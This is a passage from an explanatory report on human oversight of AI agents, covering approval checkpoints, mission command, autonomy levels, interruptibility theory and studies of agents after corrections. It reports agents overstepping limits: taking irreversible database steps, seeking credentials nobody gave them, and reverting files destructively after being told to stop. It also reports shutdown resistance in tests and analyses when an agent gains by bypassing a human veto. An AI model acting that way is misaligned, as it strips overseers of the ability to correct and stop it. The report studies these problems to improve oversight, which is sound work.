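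This is encouraging evidence, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The developers were among the users, and no group kept the old rules while the new system was in use. The researchers also built a fixed rule into the calculation by setting the penalty for a fourth postponement to infinity, so Friday could no longer delay a meeting 50 times, whatever the other numbers were.

Users also wanted fixed rules. They could forbid Friday to move meetings to lunchtime or, if they were in their office at the time of a meeting, require it to ask them. The algorithm discarded any choice that broke a rule, then found the best of the rest. No single user was able or willing to write ten rules, but ten collected from all the users removed 1,180 of 2,760 situations in one version of the model. Friday still had many strategies to choose from.

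Some users also started coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late, and some disliked having their location posted on a web page. The retrospective *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) lists privacy, social norms and adjustable autonomy among the project's main lessons.

### When more expensive delays mean fewer questions

In the researchers' calculations, the best strategy depended on the situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking first and then deciding had an expected utility of 41.9, compared with 14.8 for deciding at once. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, both strategies scored 14.6, so asking gained nothing. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored below zero in all six situations.

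They also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different abilities and response times. In 70 percent of cases, the best strategy handed over control more than once. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable person and leave it with them. When the harm grew fast, the agent usually did best to give that person a brief chance to decide, then make the decision itself. More elaborate strategies were most useful between these extremes.

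As the researchers gradually raised the penalty for rescheduling a meeting (the coordination cost), the number of situations in which Friday's policy was to ask the user rose at first and then fell. When the penalty is low, Friday can decide alone because a mistake does little harm. When it is very high, Friday can also decide alone because the meeting should almost certainly stay where it is. Friday most needs the user's judgment between these extremes, where either choice could be right.

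Raising the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting produced a similar rise and fall in the number of situations where Friday would ask, but for a different reason. When the penalty was high, Friday's own decisions were poor, but waiting for a better one would have been worse. Whether an agent should ask more when more is at stake therefore depends on whether the harm would come from a wrong decision or a late one. These results count situations in a calculated policy, so they don't show how often Friday would ask in practice.

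A fixed rule was good enough for one kind of decision. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would present at the weekly research meeting, and the harm from waiting and the pattern of bids hardly changed from week to week. The researchers replaced the MDP with three lines of code that gave the human team leader some time and then let the agent choose. When they replayed three past auctions, the simple rule closed them with 26, 20 and 23 percent of the available time remaining, compared with 25, 14 and 29 percent for the MDP. Three auctions are a small test, but the result fits the model's prediction that a strategy chosen beforehand works as long as conditions stay the same, which they don't in a long task that diverges.

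Two of the model's assumptions are hard to apply to today's agents. The first is that any answer the user gives is correct, whereas Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The second is that each decision can be treated separately. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that sending a person many decisions makes a prompt reply to any of them less likely. Someone supervising several agents will constantly have this problem, and each agent will overestimate the reply rate unless it knows about the others.

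### Levels of autonomy

A simpler approach is to choose one level of autonomy for the whole agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of companies' own agents, traces such scales back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank defined for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels proposed by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who name each level after the user's role:

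1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

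Action-class gates belong to the fourth level, where the user can specify before the task starts which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues leave two of this level's main problems open: how to keep users from approving without thinking, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential.

They argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, so developers can make a very capable agent ask often. This is useful, but the results from Electric Elves are evidence against keeping one level of autonomy for an entire task. In the database job, the approver level would have suited routine copying of records. The decision to replace the copying tool with replication needed the consultant level, because the engineer knew things about the company's needs that the agent didn't.

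Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. A change to the tools or the environment can invalidate the certificate. This correctly makes permission depend on circumstances, but renewing a certificate requires a new evaluation of the agent, which is far too slow when the change happens in the middle of a weekend's work.

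To determine an agent's level, they suggest running it on a task without help, then adding more user involvement each round until it succeeds. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, repeats their point that evaluations should measure how much involvement an agent requests. But their procedure would give the highest level to any agent that finishes the tasks alone, even if it makes choices its user would have wanted to approve. The procedure measures whether an agent needs help to succeed, but checkpoints often exist for other reasons.

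Feng and colleagues report no test of the levels, the certificates or the evaluation procedure. The risk framework's adoption of the levels shows that people find them convenient, but not that they improve oversight.

### Escalation without planned checkpoints

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct challenge to planned checkpoints. It draws on contingency theory, which holds that no single way of organizing work is best in all conditions. The paper accepts rigid verification in stable environments, but under high uncertainty it recommends that people intervene through "ad-hoc escalation rather than pre-defined checkpoints".

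In their proposal, whoever delegates a task monitors it continuously and reconsiders the arrangement when something changes. The change may be external, such as a new objective, a service outage or a security alert, or it may arise in the work itself, such as slow progress, overspending, a failed check or an agent that stops responding. The response depends mainly on whether the failure is reversible. The system may reassign the work automatically after a reversible failure, but if the failure is irreversible and the task is critical, it has to stop or call a person.

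This would handle some of Friday's failures better than a timeout did. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of a problem like the 50 delays, in which a task could be passed back and forth between barely qualified agents. They suggest cooling-off periods and rising fees to prevent it. To counter approval fatigue, they would let routine work proceed without interruption and require reviewers to justify their decisions when uncertainty is high or something unexpected happens.

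But the proposal might not have helped the engineer. The copying tool's failure on Friday night was completely reversible because the old database was intact, so under the reversibility rule the system could have switched to another method without telling her. The harm came from the new method's effect on her later gates. A requirement to involve a person in unexpected situations might have caught this, if the system recognized a change of copying method as unexpected.

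*Intelligent AI Delegation* presents a framework but reports no experiments on it, so Electric Elves remains the better tested of these approaches, although its decisions were much simpler. Its designers could list Friday's possible actions and estimate the downside of each because everyone knew what a meeting was for. An agent that has abandoned its original plan can't calculate the value of asking in the same way without information about what the person wanted the plan to achieve. Military commanders try to give their subordinates that information in a statement of intent.

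## What does mission command put in place of step-by-step approval?

Under mission command, a military superior states the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates choose how to carry it out. Armies adopted it because officers kept meeting situations their orders didn't cover, often with no quick way to ask for new orders. An agent that has left its expected path while its engineer is asleep has much the same problem. Mission command keeps approvals and reports, but ties most of them to events and information rather than to steps in a plan.

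### Orders that leave the method open

Mission command grew out of reforms that the Prussian army began after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. According to the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the reformers had realized that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, believed that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted orders to give the objective and leave tactical details to subordinates. This approach, *Auftragstaktik*, entered the German army's regulations in 1888.

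American officers received a similar rule in 1905. If an order would take a long time to arrive, or if the superior writing it couldn't fully foresee the conditions, it was to emphasize the objective and leave the means open. The less the superior could foresee, the less detail the order was to contain. People who set stage gates for a long task often do the reverse and fix details for the stages they know least about.

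A modern mission order states the result subordinates are to achieve and the reason for it. Its core is the commander's intent, a short paragraph that describes the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that should exist at the end. Subordinates use the intent to decide what to do when the plan no longer fits, and it limits what they may do on their own initiative.

The engineer in the database job might have written: "We want to close the old database on Monday. Until I agree that customers can rely on the new one, we must be able to go back without losing an order." This intent doesn't mention copying, a switch-over or a deletion, so it would still have applied after the agent changed to replication. Under it, the agent could have moved the search page at 2 a.m. but not the order service at 6, because after that move only the new database received orders.

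The U.S. Army wants soldiers two levels down to remember and understand the commander's intent. For an agent, this would mean passing the engineer's purpose on to every subagent, including the one that redirects billing. A statement of purpose may also last longer than a rule as the agent's context is summarized, because summaries tend to keep what users want built and drop how they want it done. Nobody seems to have tested whether a limit survives summarization better when the user states it as part of the desired result.

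Intent is useful only if subordinates act on it. Under what the Army calls disciplined initiative, they follow their orders until they realize the orders no longer suit the situation, then adjust and report as soon as they can. In one of the Army's examples, winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers across Sicily in July 1943, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, and some German reports overstated their numbers tenfold. The Army chose this example because it was a success, so it can't show how often improvisation goes badly.

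If there is time, subordinates report the new situation to the commander and recommend a course of action. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they act within the commander's intent. They also act when in doubt, which makes sense in a war because an enemy can exploit any delay. That default would have been wrong in the database job, where waiting until morning would have done almost no harm. An agent needs the duty to report without the bias toward action, and how long it waits should depend on the harm from delay, as in the transfer-of-control strategies of Electric Elves.

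Commanders also delegate more to people whose competence and judgment they trust, and subordinates take more initiative when they expect support for honest mistakes. The Army sees few shortcuts to this mutual trust, which grows through shared training and experience.

### Checkpoints tied to events and information

Under mission command, U.S. Army commanders still reserve certain decisions for themselves, and these work like approval gates. Commanders also keep the duty to check on their subordinates. They tighten control for phases in which many units must act together, such as a river crossing, and relax it for a pursuit.

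The first check is the back brief, in which subordinates tell the commander, before the operation begins, how they intend to carry out the mission. Ulysses S. Grant and William T. Sherman did something similar by letter in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan as early as possible. Sherman sent one within a week, adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. This showed Grant that Sherman understood how his campaign served the overall plan. A good back brief also tests whether the subordinate knows what the steps are for, whereas plan approval for an agent usually covers only the steps.

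During the operation, commanders rely on critical information requirements, a list of the facts they need for upcoming decisions. *Notes on Fourth Edition of the Commander's Critical Information Requirements* (2020), a summary of a US Joint Staff paper, describes them as a way to focus the collection and flow of information. The resulting reports should give the commander more room to decide, as well as answer separate questions.

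Many of these facts matter because of a decision point, which Byerly defines in *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units* as an event, area, line or point on the battlefield where someone has to make a tactical decision. A decision point marks when a decision is due but not which one to make.

For the database job, the engineer could have required the agent to report anything that would stop the company from going back to the old database. The decision point would then have been the first step with that effect, whether the agent copied the records or replicated them. These triggers depend far less on how the agent does the job than her three stage gates did. But the agent has to recognize when a step would prevent a return to the old database, which is harder than detecting a delete command.

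Choosing the right facts is also difficult for trained officers. In *CCIR for Complex and Uncertain Environments*, Spinuzzi found that commanders fighting insurgencies had developed their own ways of writing information requirements, which often contradicted doctrine. Spinuzzi blames the doctrine for being "ambiguous, confusing, and overly complex". An engineer who has an hour to prepare an agent's work for the weekend is unlikely to choose better.

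### Following the plan too long or leaving it too soon

In military command, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, a distant supervisor gives plans to people who deal with the situation directly (Shattuck and Woods, 2000, *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*). The plans often don't fit the situation. Shattuck and Woods cite a 1987 field study of technicians working with an expert system, in which the correct way to solve the problem differed from the prescribed one in 78 percent of cases.

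Research on nuclear plants found that operators sometimes kept following a rule after circumstances had changed, and sometimes adapted without the knowledge they needed to do it well. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes this as a double bind, in which people can be blamed for inflexibility if they stick to the procedure and for disobedience if they don't. Dekker credits the idea to Woods and Shattuck (2000), in *Distant Supervision–Local Action Given the Potential for Surprise*.

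Dekker's example is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. After smoke appeared in the cockpit, the co-pilot suggested descending rapidly and dumping fuel early. The captain wanted to work through the checklists for smoke and fire first. The fire spread, the crew lost control and all 229 people on board died. The pilots couldn't know how serious the fire was or whether a faster descent would work, so the right choice is much clearer in hindsight than it was to them.

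Stricter supervision doesn't remove the double bind. Dekker argues that pressure to comply makes people demand more evidence before they adapt, so they more often adapt too late. Giving them freedom without teaching them when and how to use it leads to more bad adaptations. The agent in the database job adapted badly when it chose replication, a sensible method that removed the company's way back. If the engineer had ordered it to keep to the plan, it might have spent the weekend retrying a broken copying tool.

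### Does the intent get through?

Shattuck and Woods tested whether subordinates interpret intent as their commander meant it. Four US Army battalion commanders each received a brigade order and wrote a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back.

Next, a researcher invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company could no longer complete its mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. The intent statements contained enough information to guide a response to either. The battalion commanders said how they expected their subordinates to respond. The company commanders reasoned aloud on video, and the battalion commanders judged the recordings.

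The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53 percent, as matching their intent. In three of these, the company commander reached the expected answer only by misreading the situation. In three others, the response differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander felt that the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 matches, or 34 percent.

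That figure may be too strict a measure. The Army wants subordinates to agree with their commander about the outcome, not necessarily the method, so a different action can still fulfill the intent. Counting the three "right lines" responses as matches gives 44 percent. The sample is also small. Even if the 32 responses had been independent, which they weren't, 11 matches would be consistent with a true rate from about 20 to 52 percent. The study also measured agreement with the commander's expectations, not whether the decisions would have worked.

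All of these rates are low for officers who shared a doctrine and had already briefed their plans back. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and longer service showed no link to a better match. A back brief about the expected plan probably reveals little about how someone will respond when the plan fails. A useful one would also ask about a few surprises, such as what the agent would do if the copying tool broke.

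The successful officers first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and the procedures, and planned to coordinate with neighboring units. Unsuccessful officers generally didn't mention the intent. Some misjudged how long a maneuver would take, others waited for more information, and others kept to their assigned mission while events nearby endangered the larger goal.

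Many of the failures therefore seem to have come from not using the intent, which is easier to fix in an agent. A scaffold can show the model the statement of intent whenever a step fails. The model might still interpret it differently from what the user meant, but the same kind of test could check this cheaply, with users in place of the battalion commanders.

### Which principles can a machine meet?

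In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues judge how far the main principles of mission command apply to machines, revising an assessment Robert Bunker published in 2020.

| Principle | Bunker's verdict | Revised verdict | Reason for the revised verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but it can't trust the commander |
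| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence | The machine can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent supplies goals and constraints for its decisions |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders can set a result without setting the method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | The machine can solve local problems inside those bounds |
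| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Machines are good at quantifying risk |

The revised verdicts draw on a fictional story in which a commander sends an autonomous vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes, ranks concealment above speed and sets two reporting triggers. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, or if a detour adds more than 5 percent to the journey time. It briefs the mission back to the commander and leaves. When dust makes it more visible, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent, and simply reports the change. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, which the commander approves afterwards.

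The 5 percent trigger is a checkpoint that doesn't depend on the path, since it would have worked just as well for a flooded road. But once the link failed, the request for approval became a notification. Going ahead was reasonable with a casualty on board, but an agent about to delete the only copy of some data should stop. As in Electric Elves, the order has to cover the case where nobody answers.

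The story is weak evidence for changing four verdicts from "yes and no" to "yes". The vehicle understands its commander's intent because Hepworth and colleagues wrote the story that way. They acknowledge elsewhere that researchers have not yet measured, formalized or even defined a machine's side of shared understanding.

They propose replacing "meaningful human control", a common standard in debates about autonomous weapons, with "meaningful human command". They use "control" to mean that a person directly oversees the system and can intervene, which they consider impractical when an enemy can jam the link or when decisions are needed faster than people can make them. Under command, a person sets the intent and the bounds, the system acts within them, and the person remains responsible for the result.

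The argument also applies outside war, because a sleeping engineer is about as hard for the system to reach as one whose link is jammed. But people can be responsible for an act without being able to prevent it. Under meaningful human command, they can judge and change the order beforehand, but can do the same for a later act only if the order requires the system to stop and ask.

### Deciding in detail beforehand

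Devitt (2023) had used the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command*, for a very different proposal. Mission orders leave the method open, but Devitt would settle as much as possible in advance. Some autonomous systems act too fast for anyone to follow, while others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. People can't speed up careful reasoning or stay alert indefinitely, so Devitt wants them to do the reasoning before the mission.

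A commander, lawyers and technical experts would first watch the system in simulated missions, slowed down or sped up to a human pace. They would then write an advance control directive describing the missions and conditions it covers, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep.

The people who write such a directive have time, expert advice and a clear head, unlike a reviewer facing a fiftieth permission prompt. The directive also records the conditions its writers assumed, and Devitt expects the system to compare them with the conditions it meets. A mismatch could then serve as a trigger. The engineer's stage gates included no such comparison, so she got no warning that the copying method had changed.

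Devitt takes as a model the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Devitt reports that these directives have helped in some cases, such as for people with dementia, but that much evidence shows no link between them and the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and no conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment, so the directives are incomplete in the same way contracts are. Devitt warns anyone planning for a battlefield to take this medical evidence seriously.

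Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to functions for which planning is feasible, and that the machine won't depart from the actions its commander authorized. Restricting functions is a good answer for a narrow job, but the claim about obedience doesn't fit agents built on language models, which have searched for credentials nobody gave them and broken rules that a summary left out. Something outside the model would have to enforce the directive for such an agent.

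The idea that consent counts only if it is informed also comes from medicine. By Devitt's standard, a commander who signs without the relevant facts is less responsible for what follows, because the decision was not fully the commander's own. The engineer didn't know about replication when she approved the record counts, so her approval is poor evidence that she accepted it.

### What an agent lacks as a subordinate

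Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that the US military should treat agents as subordinates and command them by intent. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, also runs dozens of agents at home to look for underpriced computer hardware. These agents work within a stated intent even when Nichols is out of reach. This is practical experience, but Nichols admits that nobody else audits the setup, and the worst outcome is that Nichols loses money.

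One objection is that agents lack the shared training that lets officers predict one another. A commander who has seen a captain handle a difficult operation can reasonably assume the captain can handle simpler ones. Agents' abilities are more uneven. Nichols cites METR results in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

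Nichols would therefore qualify agents for particular missions, much as armies certify units for particular tasks. Hepworth and colleagues likewise imagine a vehicle that has completed months of training and certification for evacuations. Qualifying agents by mission has the same weakness as the autonomy certificates Feng and colleagues proposed, because an agent qualified to copy databases may switch to replicating them partway through the job.

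Copies of the same model share their training, so people can learn about the others from experience with one. But Nichols points out that a hidden fault can also affect every agent that uses the same model, unlike one soldier's bad day, which doesn't affect a thousand others. Once someone finds the fault in one copy, they can correct it in all of them.

The lack of mutual trust may matter less than it seems. Subordinates need to trust their commander partly because they otherwise hesitate to take initiative, but the agents in Anthropic's incident log took, if anything, too much initiative. The engineer needs justified confidence in the agent, which she can get from tests and audits but not from a friendly working relationship, however well the agent writes its reports.

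Personal accountability is harder to replace. An officer who exceeds the commander's intent can lose their career or face a court. Nichols accepts that an agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind, so the human commander bears the whole burden. Hepworth and colleagues assign accountability to the military unit as a team. Both approaches help settle who is responsible after something goes wrong, but neither gives the agent an officer's personal reasons for caution.

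Limits on access and criteria for when to abort or escalate can partly replace step-by-step approval. Nichols notes that military orders routinely set such criteria in advance. An agent commanded by intent would therefore still have some planned checkpoints.

Headquarters with plenty of data may also slide back into directing every step. Moltke considered the advantage of constant personal intervention largely illusory, because commanders who do their subordinates' work can no longer do all of their own. Shattuck and Woods add that a supervisor needs the most information during a surprise, when the people who could provide it are busiest. Nichols sees centralization as a recurring mistake when technology advances quickly. Hepworth and colleagues instead expect the growing volume of information to push decisions downward. Both could be right, since more data makes central control more tempting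 but less workable.

The temptation to intervene is stronger with agents than with human subordinates, because a scaffold can log every action and hold any of them for approval. Some military objections to intervening are also weaker for agents. Moltke warned that interference destroys subordinates' effectiveness, but a paused agent doesn't lose morale and can usually report its status in seconds. The supervisor's attention is still the bottleneck, so a company that reacts to an incident by adding approval prompts may only make approval fatigue worse.

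Critical information requirements address this by having the supervisor choose the few facts that justify interrupting her. If she chooses the wrong ones, she has to notice the problem herself and stop the agent in time.

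## Does being able to interrupt an agent make planned checkpoints unnecessary?

People can stop an interruptible agent at moments they didn't plan for, but they still need to know when to stop it. The engineer in the database job could have pressed a stop button whether the agent was copying records or replicating them, without having foreseen either. Research on interruptible agents is mainly about letting people stop or redirect an agent mid-task without the agent learning to prevent or seek the interruption.

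### Noticing in time

If nobody responds, an agent at an approval gate waits, while one that can only be interrupted keeps going. A working stop button would not have helped at 6 a.m. on Saturday, because the engineer was asleep.

People who are watching do stop agents that visibly go wrong. In one case from *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, a user asked an agent to edit a README file, but it started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Nothing in the database job looked as visibly wrong as this.

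*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents involving three coding agents from public reports. No report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began. People noticed during the action in nine incidents, after it but before it had further effects in five, and only after the damage in 16. In 13 incidents, the action was irreversible or could have affected credentials, outside services or a production system. People rarely report an agent that they stopped in time, and Yan chose well-documented cases, so the counts don't measure how often people notice too late.

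### Learning without avoiding the stop button

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards, so interruptions that reduce its reward can teach it to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The reward for carrying therefore averages 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in. Another agent might learn to disable its off button.

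Their solution is to make an interruption temporarily replace the agent's behavior, so that it doesn't appear to the agent as part of the task. The designer specifies what triggers an interruption, such as an operator's signal or the edge of a cliff, and an interruption policy, which is what the agent does next, such as standing still or backing away. A number θ sets the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect. If *I* is 1 when there is a trigger and 0 otherwise, the probability that the agent takes action *a* is:

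θ × *I* × P(*a* under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × *I*) × P(*a* under the agent's own policy)

The stop button is designed to fail sometimes, because an agent that people always stopped in the same place would never learn what lies beyond it. The probability that an interruption succeeds, θ, therefore starts below 1 and approaches 1 over time. If θ = 1 − 1/ln *t*, for example, about 7 percent of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller numerator in the fraction makes the button more reliable but gives the agent less chance to explore.

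An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the old estimate toward a target:

- Q-learning's target is the reward plus γ times the value of the *best* next action.
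- Sarsa's target is the reward plus γ times the value of the next action the agent *actually takes*.

An interruption changes what the agent does next but not what would have been best, so it biases Sarsa but not Q-learning. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, an agent can earn 1 per step on a route where it risks interruption, or 0.9 per step by staying away. Later rewards are discounted by γ, a number below 1. With γ at 0.5, the routes are worth 2 and 1.8 without interruptions. If interruptions take effect at least half the time and the agent loses that step's reward each time, the first route is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid it. Sarsa can avoid this bias with a small change, updating its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

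The proof for these algorithms assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, an agent that keeps trying every action in all of them, and a correct reward function. Because every situation can be reached from every other, the proof doesn't cover irreversible actions, which are the ones people most need to stop. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for environments where mistakes can be permanent, but only for an idealized agent that no computer could run.

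"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether all algorithms, such as those that adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Most reinforcement learning for language models adjusts the policy directly. A language model's parameters also normally stay fixed while it works, so the theory applies to what the model learns in training, not to what it does during a task.

If an agent knows about a planned checkpoint, such as an interruption at 2 a.m. every night, it should not resist the pause and should also prepare for it, so that its unfinished work is disrupted as little as possible. Orseau and Armstrong write that this "may require a completely different solution".

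### When an agent gains from a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would want to keep its off switch. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, propose the action and wait for a possible veto, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

Suppose moving the order service is worth +10 if the engineer no longer needs the old database and −20 if she does, and the agent is 80 percent sure she doesn't. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent proposes the move first and she always decides correctly, the move goes ahead only if she doesn't need the database, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Her veto therefore adds 4, which gives the agent a reason to leave the switch alone.

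The table shows how much the agent gains by waiting for her decision instead of acting at once:

| Agent's certainty that the move is good | Engineer never errs | She errs 10% of the time | She errs 25% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4.00 | 2.80 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.05 | −1.63 |
| 99% | 0.20 | −0.81 | −2.33 |

The agent gains less from deferring to the engineer as it becomes more certain or she makes more errors. When the gain is negative, the agent does better by bypassing her. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

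A tired reviewer mostly errs by approving too much. Suppose the engineer vetoed 13.6 percent of bad moves, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, and 3 percent of good ones, roughly the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse ordinary requests. Her veto would be worth only 0.30 to an agent that was 80 percent certain its move was good, and its value would be negative if the agent was more than about 90 percent certain. Approval fatigue would therefore weaken both the oversight and this agent's reason to accept it.

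The original game assumes that people err mainly when little is at stake, which isn't true of those testers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the agent would choose for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

Overconfidence is dangerous in this model because the agent acts on its estimate even when the estimate is wrong. An agent as overconfident as those Kaddour and colleagues tested would bypass vetoes it needed. Designers could make an agent less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this reduces the value it produces, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

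The game also covers only one decision, and the person's response is the agent's only source of information about what they want. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. A more basic limit is that the agent announces its action and waits, as it would at an approval gate. The game therefore gives an agent a reason to respect such gates, but it doesn't help a person who has to notice a problem unprompted.

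Some language-model agents have resisted shutdown in tests, so developers still need to check that a stop works.

### What language models do after an interruption

A scaffold can stop a language-model agent by no longer running its tool calls. Redirecting the agent is harder, because the model has to give up conclusions it has already built on.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted open-weight models while they were reasoning about math and programming problems. When forced to answer early, some models continued reasoning inside the answer, which could make it ten times its usual length. When told to hurry, some stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30 percent. Corrections to the problem reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60 percent when they arrived late. The models' reasoning often expressed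 doubt that the correction was genuine. Adding a short note, written as if the model had verified the correction itself, solved this on the easier math tests but not on the hardest problems. These were mostly small models without tools, so the types of failure are more relevant here than the percentages.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents on 165 web tasks. Each agent started with an incomplete or mistaken request and received a message completing or correcting it 60 percent of the way through its original run. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 percent of the tasks. It failed 1 of the 22 tasks it had completed without the message, while Mistral Large 3 failed 5 of 14. Some of those failures may be due to chance variation between runs.

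An agent can accept a correction without acting on it. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's search form and reported times for the wrong route.

The newest models still have this difficulty. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revised the user's goal during 181 web tasks, and five models fully succeeded on 28 to 43 percent of them. Each revision came when the agent reached a milestone that any successful run should pass, such as seeing the first search results. Stage gates could use such milestones, although in the study a model had to judge when the agent had reached one.

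In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a change more cleanly. They saved a coding agent's state partway through a task, then continued from it twice, once as before and once with a change to the code, the tools, the goal or the available evidence. All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67 to 25 percent, and fewer than a third of its runs that succeeded without the change also succeeded with it. When evidence had gone out of date, as Friday's record count did in the database job, no system succeeded in both versions.

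These drops are so large partly because Huang and colleagues chose changes that could ruin an otherwise successful run if the agent ignored them, and because one failed check was enough to fail the run. Everyday changes are probably less damaging. Still, a person who interrupts an agent to correct it can't assume the correction will work.

Results also depend on what the agent keeps after the interruption. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, rewriting the instructions while preserving the browser's state improved results, but resetting the browser made them worse. Huang and colleagues told five systems about the change, let them read the current state and removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps added 6 to 9 percentage points, and removing the old conversation helped most in four of the five systems. An interrupted agent may therefore do best if it keeps its work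 and loses its old conversation, but it would also lose any checkpoint that existed only in that conversation.

An interruption can keep an agent from finishing what it was doing, even if it doesn't change the task. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) interrupted five voice agents while they were reporting results. The agents were instructed to resume the report afterward. They did so 74 percent of the time after a simple pause but only 49 percent after a question, although every agent answered the question.

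### What a stop can break

Suppose the engineer wakes at 7 a.m. on Saturday, sees the search page running on the new database and presses stop. Orders have already moved to the new database, but billing, which was due to move at 9, still reads the old one, so it misses new orders as they come in. Letting the agent continue may be the quickest way to return to a consistent state.

A stop can also interrupt an action partway through. Killing a program while it is writing a file may leave the file incomplete. Databases guard against this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. But an open transaction can lock records that other programs need until the database cancels it. Subagents may wait for a result that never comes, or keep running because the stop reached only the main agent. Outside services also have their own state. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey,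 points out that stopping an agent's speech doesn't cancel an action the agent has already started.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) gives rules for what a scaffold should do after a stop. The scaffold should start no new tool calls or model requests, and it should show every call that had started as finished, failed or not run. Even Joshi's own scaffold failed at least one part of the checklist item on stopping, though it passed a test of the first rule.

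When a person types a message telling an agent to stop, the model decides what stopping involves, unlike when the scaffold enforces the stop. In one of Yan's incidents, a user typed "STOP" when an agent began edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then reverted the files with a destructive command without checking for unsaved work. Across the 30 incidents, human intervention fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In the other eight, nobody tried to intervene or the outcome is unknown.

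### Going back, and stopping where it is safe

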